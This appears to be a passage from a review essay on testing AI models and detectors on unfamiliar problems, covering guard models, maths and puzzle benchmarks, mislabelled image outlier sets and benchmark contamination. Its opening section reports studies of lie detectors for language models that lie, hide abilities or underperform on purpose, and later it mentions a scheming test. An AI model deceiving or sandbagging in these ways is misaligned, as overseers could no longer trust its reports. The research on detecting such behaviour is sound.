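The closest parallel to MOOD is the lie-detection experiment in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled answers in 12 situations that can lead language models to lie, such as pressure to agree with a user or to hide an ability. They trained Gemma 3 models to detect half the types of lies and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in training, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the withheld types, hardly better than asking an untrained detector whether the model had lied.

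Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help here either. Whether a detector caught a new type of lie depended on its surface similarity to the lies in training. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also caught models that played chess badly on purpose. In both cases, the model pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught deliberate underperformance.

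*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors on a cause of lying that was absent from their training, rather than on a new subject. The researchers trained the detectors on models prompted to lie, then tested them on 13 models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that the user is a woman. For three detectors that use a model's internal activity or its answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained lies, where 0.5 is chance.

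Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to keep the same secret about the user's gender, which helps explain the drop. Two of the detectors did badly on these models too, so the behaviour alone was enough to make them fail. The third scored 0.85, which suggests that training the lie into the model caused its drop. MOOD has no such control, so it can't separate the possible reasons for a low recall. Cooney and colleagues also report that Liars' Bench, an earlier collection of prompted and trained lies, found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings.

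In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets from the training of classifiers that recognise malicious prompts. A simple classifier using the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets it was trained on. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both.

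A withheld dataset may contain the same kinds of attack as the others, so Fomin's method tests for new sources more than for new types of failure. MOOD changes the source and the type of failure together, since nearly every withheld type comes from a single source or method of generation. Feng and colleagues checked that length and reading difficulty don't identify the failures, but a guard model might still miss a type partly because of its format. A benchmark builder with two datasets for each type could measure the effects of source and type separately by withholding one of a type's datasets and then both.

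None of these designs can test a finished product whose training data are secret. For such products, *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a changing collection of small tests based on recently discovered failures, with some tests kept private and run by independent testers. The collection would need constant additions, because the failures would be new only until developers heard of them. Dorn and colleagues built only one test, which was of a different kind. It contains 200 records of AI agents playing text adventure games, and in half of the records the agents were instructed to act unethically.

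Its successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), no longer tests for unknown failures. It compared 33 finished safety filters on 11 known categories of harmful content, and the best caught between 93% and 96%. These results are useful for choosing a filter, but they correspond to MOOD's 90.8%, not its 31.3%.

A private test also needs several types of failure. In a July 2026 lie-detection contest, the organisers published scores on two test sets and kept a third hidden for the final ranking. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the teams, a simple language-model judge had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one of the two sets and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI also took five detectors based on internal activity and tested them on a wider range of deception. Each scored significantly below chance on at least one unfamiliar kind, meaning it tended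 to rate lies as more honest than the truth.

### From MOOD to production systems

The withheld failures are absent from the guard models' safety training, but the underlying models were pretrained on web text that discusses flattery, deceit and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that a model learns which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from later training. The low scores support this view. The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, for example, flagged none of the insecure code.

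The high scores are harder to interpret, because a guard model may have learned to recognise controlling behaviour from its safety training, the web, or both. If the web helped, recall could be lower than on MOOD for a failure that nobody has written about yet. The scheming test may also be easier than detecting real scheming, because the assistant states its harmful plan in writing. The guard model still missed 63% of those conversations.

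Other differences could make production systems better than MOOD's results suggest. The guard models are small by current standards, are built on pretrained models from 2024 and were trained on a deliberately narrow range of failures. Larger models did somewhat better, with average recall on the new types rising from 21.5% for the smallest Qwen model to 28.5% for the largest.

A much larger model may not need special training. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B could detect lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when they simply asked it whether a model had lied. It isn't known how many similar examples it had seen in training, so this is not evidence that it recognises new kinds of lie. But it is a good reason not to use a small guard model's recall to estimate a large one's.

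A developer can measure this directly because it has the full training data for its own guard model. It could remove every example of one failure type, retrain the model and measure recall on the removed examples, then do the same for other types. This takes one training run per type, and the developer could publish the results without releasing the data.

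## Writing unfamiliar problems for language models

A developer can leave a type of failure out of its own guard model's training data, but most people who test language models couldn't choose what the models were trained on. They have to write problems that weren't in the training data, which is harder with text than with images.

It is harder to distort text than images without changing the right answer. Adding fog to a photograph of a dog doesn't change the label, but changing a few words in a sentence can, and the safe changes tend to be mild. *aiXamine* (2025) describes a set of safety tests for language models, including one in which the model judges the tone of 9,592 altered sentences. Some alterations replace single words, such as "do" with "doth", and others paraphrase the sentence in another style. A model trained on the web has presumably read a fair amount of Shakespeare, so words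 like "doth" may not be unfamiliar to it.

Language models also have no fixed list of answers, so a problem can be new in its subject, wording, length or required method. Almost any public text may be in the training data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test datasets are OOD for the models, and its OOD results depend on that assumption.

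### A control for difficulty

Even a problem that is certainly new may also be harder than the familiar ones. Suppose a model solves 90% of familiar problems and 60% of new ones. Interpreting the drop requires a reference solver for whom both sets are equally familiar, such as a copy of the model trained on both kinds, or people who have practised neither:

effect of unfamiliarity = model's drop − reference solver's drop

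If the reference solver's accuracy falls from 92% to 80%, difficulty explains about 12 points of the model's 30-point drop, and unfamiliarity could explain the other 18. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both solvers' accuracy by the same amount, which is only plausible if they do about equally well on the familiar problems. People are the cheaper reference, but they don't always find the same problems hard as a model does. A retrained copy of the model is a better reference, but it requires access to the model's training.

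### Datasets from different sources

In the oldest of four common designs, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on others. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that earlier researchers had often picked test datasets by popularity, and that some of these datasets closely resembled the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, has 20 datasets for five tasks, such as judging sentiment and finding names in a text. For each task, they chose one large, varied training dataset and three test datasets that came from different sources, differed in meaning and caused large drops in accuracy.

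For sentiment, the training data are Amazon reviews, which a model labels positive, negative or neutral. Yuan and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between two datasets' average features (times 100 in this table). T5-large is a language model they trained on the Amazon reviews, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is a general model that answered without examples. The last two columns give accuracy in per cent:

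| Test dataset | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 100 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| IMDb (film reviews, not in BOSS) | 36.7 | 92.7 | not tested |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| DynaSent (sentences meant to fool models) | 57.3 | 47.4 | 74.5 |

Of the four other datasets, DynaSent is the most similar to Amazon, but T5-large did worst on it. DynaSent's creators collected sentences that models often misclassify, so the difficulty of those sentences probably explains much of the drop. IMDb and SST both consist of film reviews, but IMDb has no neutral ones, which makes its reviews easier to classify. Yuan and colleagues preferred SST partly because T5-large did worse on it. Choosing datasets by the size of the drop has the same flaw as filtering photographs by a model's mistakes,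 since both can select examples that are difficult rather than unfamiliar.

A matched control would be a second T5-large trained on DynaSent's own training set of more than 90,000 sentences. If it scored close to 90% on the test sentences, the first model did poorly because they were unfamiliar. If it scored near 50%, the test sentences are hard or badly labelled.

Yuan and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by putting worked examples in its prompt. On DynaSent, the model scored 79.1% with examples from DynaSent and 77.2% with examples from Amazon. For tweets the figures were 66.8% and 65.3%, and for SST they were nearly equal. Not knowing a dataset's conventions apparently lowered the model's scores only slightly, although a handful of examples is a much weaker treatment than retraining.

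GPT-3.5 Turbo beat T5-large by 27 points on DynaSent, but it may have been trained on the dataset rather than being more robust. Yuan and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of these datasets are OOD for large language models, and they consider the passage of time the only confirmed shift. BOSS therefore no longer works as a test of general models. It still suits small classifiers whose training data are known, although these have usually been pretrained on web text too.

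### Familiar problems with changed details

A builder can also start from problems the model has probably seen and change the details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. They also made versions with extra steps and versions with a clause that looks relevant but isn't. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

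| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that one explanation is overlap between the original problems and the training data. More generally, they suggest that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

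The drops in the second column are small for a test with 100 original questions. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, and Gemma's drop was 7.9. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) call for basic statistics in such evaluations. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. They reply that someone who understands a school maths problem should get it right whatever the people in it are called, and that the models didn't. This is a fair point about consistency, but a model that makes random errors would also be inconsistent, even if it hadn't memorised anything.

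The new numbers were also slightly larger, with more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because 98.3% of Gemma's written calculations were correct on the new questions, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But if a solution takes four calculations and a single error makes it wrong, those rates give 93.4% and 95.7% correct solutions, a gap of 2.3 points. Arithmetic could then account for more than a quarter of Gemma's drop. It can't account for the sharp drop on questions with two extra clauses, but those questions are harder by design, so a lower score doesn't show that they were unfamiliar.

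Irrelevant clauses caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but o1-mini wrongly subtracted the five small ones and got 185. Another question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The benchmark's answer ignores the donation, but a sensible person might well subtract it, assuming it would not be mentioned otherwise.

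Ambiguous questions seem to explain much of the effect. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original result reappeared when all the questions were included, but shrank drastically when the ambiguous ones were removed. The 2024 finding is therefore a poor guide to current models, and probably overstated the weakness of the old ones.

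An easy control for changed names and numbers is to write 100 new problems in the style of GSM8K, make templates from them, and measure the drop in accuracy from the new problems to their variants. No model has seen the new problems, so that drop reflects larger numbers and other side effects of the templates. Only a larger drop on the GSM8K questions would suggest that familiarity with them had helped.

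Mirzadeh and colleagues tried showing two models eight solved examples that contained irrelevant clauses. This made no difference to Llama 3 8B's performance on problems with such clauses and slightly hurt Phi-3's. The researchers take this as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning. The result also counts against unfamiliarity as the cause, since eight examples should have made irrelevant clauses at least somewhat familiar.

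### New combinations and new strategies

Changing the numbers leaves the method of solution alone. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wanted problems whose method is new relative to a known training set. They wrote 40 programs that generate maths problems and compute the answers, each built around one method, and then tested models at three kinds of distance from their training:

- Exploratory problems need the same method on a larger case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on octagons.
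- Compositional problems need two methods together that the model has practised only separately.
- Transformative problems look familiar, but the usual method is hopeless.

As an example of the last kind, a model might train on counting the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, where going through the cases works well. It is then tested on counting the words of length n that can be formed from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases becomes unwieldy here, but the model can start from the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters. Only the three words that repeat a single letter throughout use too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

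Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 1,000 problems per setting by rewarding correct answers. On logic puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 points on puzzles of the trained sizes and 53 on larger ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points on the trained sizes but only 8 on larger ones. On compositional problems, it improved a lot at the separate skills but usually little at combining them. On transformative problems, its score mostly stayed near zero. It did unusually well on the transformative problems about matrix rank before training but got worse afterwards, perhaps because training made it keep using the practised method.

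This is better evidence than a drop on a public dataset, because the researchers know what the last stage of training contained. But the test problems are also harder. After training on greatest common divisors at difficulty levels 1 to 4, the model solved 3% of level-5 problems, the same as before. Level 5 has larger numbers, which a small model may be unable to handle even with training. A control would be to train another copy of Qwen on level 5 and test it on fresh level-5 problems. If that copy also solved 3%, the first result would not show a failure to generalise. The same control would work for the other two kinds, and it matters most for the transformative ones, since many people who know the standard methods would also miss the shortcuts.

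Sun and colleagues also gave the problems to four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. All scored near 100% on the easiest level and fell towards zero on the hardest. Nobody outside the companies knows what these models trained on, so this part of the study can test only the effect of difficulty. It does show that models can fail for reasons other than not knowing the method. When DeepSeek-R1 got matrix problems wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning at the lowest level and less than 40% at level 7. At level 7 it guessed more, but the calculations it did carry out were more reliable.

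Those scores are now out of date. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. A model that can do that can clearly use strategies beyond the standard ones, though it might still fail some of OMEGA's problems.

### Training a model from nothing

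Qwen had already been trained on a large amount of web text, some of which may have contained the combinations that Sun and colleagues withheld. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch in DataAlchemy, an artificial environment where the researchers control every example. They varied how the test problems differed from the training problems in task, length and format. Step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, worked on problems close to the training data but broke down on problems further from it. The researchers conclude that it imitates reasoning in the training data and is "a brittle mirage" elsewhere.

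Training a model on data that exclude the changed task, length or format leaves less doubt than any other design about what is new to the model. It also makes a matched control easy to build. One can train a second model of the same size on data that include the change, and any difference between the two models on the same problems is then due to familiarity.

Results from small models may not apply to large ones. A model trained on only a few artificial operations has little reason to learn that operations can be recombined, whereas a large model has been trained on a huge variety of problems that involve recombining them. Variety helped in the CLIP experiments, where models trained on more photographs needed fewer drawings to reach the same accuracy. However, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a wide range of text and still failed at most of OMEGA's new combinations, so the pattern isn't limited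 to models trained only on artificial tasks, though seven billion parameters is small by current standards.

Repeating the controlled experiment with larger models and more varied training could settle this by showing whether the failures shrink. Without that evidence, the study shows how models like those it tested can fail, but it doesn't establish a limit on step-by-step reasoning in general. The recent results on ARC-AGI make such a general limit look rather unlikely.

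### Rules the model has to learn during the test

In the fourth design, each problem has its own rules, which the model has to work out while solving it. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that François Chollet started in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the transformation that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require basic notions such as objects and counting, but almost no language or outside knowledge. This avoids the problem that nearly all public text may be in the training data.

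ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the series, looks for tasks that are fairly easy for people and hard for AI. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* reported that Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3% when the foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's contest, where systems run offline on hidden puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026.

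ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for such games, lists 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers run and 55 reserved for the contest. It also gives the scoring rule. If a game has L levels and the agent completes the first k, its score is the smaller of two fractions:

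(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and

[sum over completed levels of l × min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²)] / (1 + 2 + … + L)

Here l is the level number, hₗ is how many actions the human baseline took on that level and aₗ is how many the agent took. Suppose an agent completes all three levels of a game, matches the human's action count on the first two and takes twice as many actions on the third. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 6, or 62.5%. An agent that finished every level with ten times as many actions as the human would get 1%.

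In their paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers report that people can solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. Given the formula, some of those systems may have solved levels slowly. The scores had changed completely by the autumn. The following are from ARC Prize's *Results*, in per cent:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5 | 7.8 |
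| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 61.4 | 10.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8 | 100.0 |

ARC-AGI-3 no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another, but it still distinguishes them from weaker ones. Inkling 2 Small does well on the grid puzzles but makes almost no progress in the games.

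Some of the rise comes from the test setup. OpenAI found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when the software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With those changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the later model scored at best 62.7% with the standard software, which carries over only the notes a model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning. A low score could therefore result from the model losing what it had learned rather than from the game's novelty. Even 62.7% is far above the spring scores, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

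These are strong results for learning new rules, at least within this kind of game. The contest entries support them, because the builders describe how their entries work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about the rules with a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. None of its weights were trained on the test games, so it learned what it knows about each game's rules by playing.

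A game's rules may be new to a model even when the type of task is familiar. Since March, developers have been able to have their models practise on the public games and on thousands of similar ones they invent, and a model that has done so is already used to strange grids with no instructions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system that had solved all 25 public games by late July, when the best general model in the table above scored 30.2% on games it couldn't practise on. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, called Astra's ability to build a model of a game's rules impressive but said that nobody knows how robust it is. A new format would test that robustness better than more games of the same sort.

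The human results are a better difficulty control than those in BOSS, GSM-Symbolic or OMEGA. They show that the games can be solved, but a model that knew the rules might still find them hard, since the organisers look for tasks that AI finds hard, and the model might misread the grid or plan badly. To test whether discovering the rules is the obstacle, a tester could give one copy of a model the written rules and let another copy discover them. If the copy with the rules does far better, discovering them was the obstacle, but if both copies fail, the obstacle was something else.

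On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, ten entries from three companies all score 98.5% on ARC Prize's list. They may all be missing the same few puzzles. If so, someone should check whether the official answers are right.

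## Checking the labels and keeping the test unused

A wrong label in a detection test lowers the scores of detectors that classify the item correctly. Suppose 20 of 100 supposed outliers really show one of the classifier's categories, such as a dog in the corner of a beach photograph. A perfect detector flags only the 80 real outliers, so it appears to miss 20%. Its AUROC is about 0.90, because it scores the 20 mislabelled images the same way as the normal ones.

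Label errors can also change how detectors rank. A weaker detector, built on a network that fails to recognise small dogs, might catch 76 of the 80 real outliers and wrongly flag 12 of the 20 mislabelled images. It would appear to miss only 12% of the outliers and rank above the perfect detector.

### Mislabelled outliers in ImageNet tests

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for such errors in the popular outlier sets for ImageNet classifiers. They searched 400 random images from each set for objects from ImageNet's thousand categories, ignoring unclear cases. Several sets come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes those categories.

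| Outlier set | Source | Images showing a known category |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | An earlier ImageNet contest | 26.9% |
| Textures | Patterned objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
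| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlapping categories, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others come from objects that happen to appear in an image, like a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Comparing category names can't find these objects. After other researchers had removed four overlapping categories from Textures, about 20% of the remaining images still showed something from an ImageNet category.

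The labelling errors lowered the scores of good networks. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole beside an empty desert road and the oranges behind a flying fox, and both images counted as missed outliers. The weaker ResNet-50 recognised neither object, so its low confidence counted as correct.

After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the mislabelled images, the transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 points on Species and 19.6 on Places with plain confidence, and by 33.2 and 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses were images of known objects.

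Label errors may partly explain why near outliers look so hard to detect. Lee and Kang list SSB-hard as one of the two near sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is mislabelled, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.79 on it, and an average of about 0.90 across both near sets if the other has no errors. The detector ASH, which scores 0.78 on near outliers, would then be closer to the maximum than it seems.

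### NINCO and its unit tests

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a known object, along with any they were unsure about. They also read ImageNet's category names strictly. For example, one category lists "orangutan" next to the Latin name of the Bornean species, so they excluded Sumatran orangutans as well.

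A thousand categories are too many to keep in mind, so the researchers displayed a network's top five predictions beside each image. This is sensible, but any remaining errors probably involve objects that the network also missed.

Even on clean labels, the best combination of network and detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they confuse with bagels. The seals can be identified, since a network trained on ImageNet-21K classified 92% of them as fur seals.

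NINCO includes 17 "unit tests", sets of simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. A detector fails a unit test if it misses more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector passed the all-black, all-white and all-grey tests with one vision transformer, but missed every image in those tests with a ConvNeXt network. The Mahalanobis detector and two related detectors each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These failures matter in practice because a camera with a covered lens produces a black image. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep the unit tests out of the average score, where good results on photographs could hide a complete failure on black images.

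### ImageNet-OOD

A correctly labelled outlier can still be easy to detect for the wrong reason if it comes from a different website or has a different style. *ImageNet-OOD* reduces this problem by taking its outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images the same way as for ImageNet. The benchmark has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Its builders removed every category above or below a known one in the ImageNet hierarchy. They also removed all living things, because categories of living things overlap in ways the hierarchy doesn't record ("herbivore" includes cattle). They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and six hours on a final review of the images. If one person did that review, each image got about 0.7 seconds, so NINCO's labels are probably more reliable. The two sets complement each other, since more than half of NINCO's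 classes are species, which this set excludes.

The set largely erased the apparent progress of newer detectors. Here are average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence (MSP) | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Max-Logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |

No detector in the study beat plain confidence by a full point on ImageNet-OOD. Further experiments suggest that the newer detectors react strongly to covariate shift. The classifier still identified a zoomed-in ostrich correctly with 98% confidence, but ViM's score for the image fell from above 99% of the outliers' scores to above only 62% of them. Detectors applied to untrained networks, which have not learned from any images, should perform near chance. They did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred photographs and pass noisy ones.

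Newer detectors can help with unfamiliar categories. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that they clearly outperformed plain confidence on NINCO when used with a transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K. The 13 networks, by contrast, had trained only on ImageNet.

Older test sets can stay in use after better ones appear. A 2025 paper by Liang, Hou and colleagues, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses NINCO and ImageNet-OOD but also ImageNet-O, a fifth of which is mislabelled.

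### How a test gets used up

A correctly labelled test soon stops being useful if developers train on its items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have only learned to continue text. It gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a public benchmark, then let the model keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers. It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them, and 80.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

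When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The drop is good evidence that ERNIE was trained on test items, but a poor estimate of how much that training helped. On GSM8K, the adjustment cut ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the highest possible adjusted score was 19.9%, because ERNIE had reproduced the rest of the problems. It solved about 86% of the problems it hadn't reproduced, compared with 92% of those it had. ERNIE may be good at school maths, or it may also have memorised problems that it didn't happen to write out. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing it on new problems.

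Training a model on a test's outlier types, even without using any test items, can leave the test unable to measure how the model handles unfamiliar outliers. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers. A transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.921 with plain confidence and 0.962 with the Mahalanobis distance. They then trained a small classifier on top of the transformer, using the normal training images and a few labelled images from each outlier class. The AUROC rose to 0.987 with one image per outlier class and to 0.995 with ten.

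Using ten images in total removed about two-thirds of the error that the Mahalanobis detector had left, though some of the improvement may have come from a change in the scoring rule. In a similar test with bacterial DNA, a few examples per class raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.885.

Fort and colleagues recommend this for teams that already know some of the outliers they will meet. But as with Outlier Exposure, the score then shows little about performance on unknown outliers. A search for copied images would not reveal this problem, because the ten images are not in the test. Fine-tuning a network on LAION-C's distortions has the same effect. A builder therefore has to search the training data for outlier types as well as individual items, as Feng and colleagues did for MOOD.

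Test data is also no longer unseen once researchers use it to choose a detector's settings. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found this to be common with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images that has training and test sets but no validation set for tuning. Tuning on the test set is more tempting with OOD benchmarks than with ordinary ones, because the best settings for OOD data can be very different from the best ones for the training data.

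Tuning on the test's own outliers inflates the score by an amount that depends on how much one tunes. Lee and Kang found that choosing a single number this way raised AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with choosing it on other outlier sets. The 0.5-point increase is more than half of the largest gain over plain confidence on ImageNet-OOD.

When people keep using a test to pick the best-scoring model, the winning score tends to be too high. Suppose 20 models would each get 90% on an unlimited supply of items. On a test with 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of about 0.95 points, so the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.8 points too high. With 100 models, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high. The error is smaller when the models are versions of one model, because they make similar mistakes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal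 questions, cites an audit of the leaderboard Chatbot Arena which found that companies had tested dozens of private model variants and published the best.

*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes, from a contestant's side, a contest whose public score covered only 103 images. An improvement of 0.003, with a standard error of 0.005 to 0.008, had only a 60% to 70% chance of being in the right direction. Only changes worth more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private images.

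### Separate outliers for tuning

The easiest way to keep the test unused is to tune on different outlier types from those in the test. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses tuning outliers that share no categories with the test outliers. The DNA benchmark separates the two sets by date, with 60 classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning and 60 discovered later for testing. This split resembles real use, where the unknown bacteria are those nobody has described yet.

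Each outlier type reserved for tuning leaves one fewer for the test. If a builder sets aside ten of 30 randomly drawn types, a perfect record on the other 20 limits the share of types failed to 14%, compared with 10% for a perfect record on all 30.

The choice of tuning outliers also affects the results. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different sets from OpenOOD, and the scores varied enough to change the ranking. They propose tuning without outside outliers. Their method retrains the classifier several times, leaving out a few of its classes each time, and tunes the detector to recognise the missing classes. In their tests, this worked better than tuning on noise images for detectors with many settings, and about equally well for simpler ones.

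Lee and Kang had less success with the method. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than a detector with nothing to tune, and the setting it chose varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out. For a detector with one setting, a separate outlier set seems safer, provided the builder names the set and everyone uses it.

### Private labels and private items

Tuning a model on the test is harder when the test labels are private. Ding and colleagues withhold the test labels of 200 of their 2,446 tabular datasets and score submissions on a public leaderboard. MVTec AD 2, a benchmark for finding defects in manufactured goods, has three test sets with public images, but only one has public labels (*SuperADD*, 2026). A server scores submissions on the other two, one of which includes lighting that is absent from the training images.

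Withholding only the labels lets researchers run their own models, but anyone can look at a photograph of a defective part and mark the defect. The tables are harder to label by eye, but many come from a public collection, so a determined person could probably find the labeled originals.

Keeping the items private as well prevents this, but then the organisers have to run every model themselves. For a closed model, that means sending the items to the company that made it.

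Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five ways information about the answers can reach a model. Keeping the test set secret, even perfectly, blocks only one of them, which is training on the items. The model may still have trained on the documents behind the items, such as the published case reports used to write a private medical test. It may have learned the outcome of an event that the test asks it to predict, or trained on other items with the same pattern. It may also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

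The main problem for an OOD benchmark is that a model may have already trained on the kinds of outliers in the test. Keeping the test images secret doesn't prevent this, because the training data may include other photographs of fog, for example.

### Markers and submission limits

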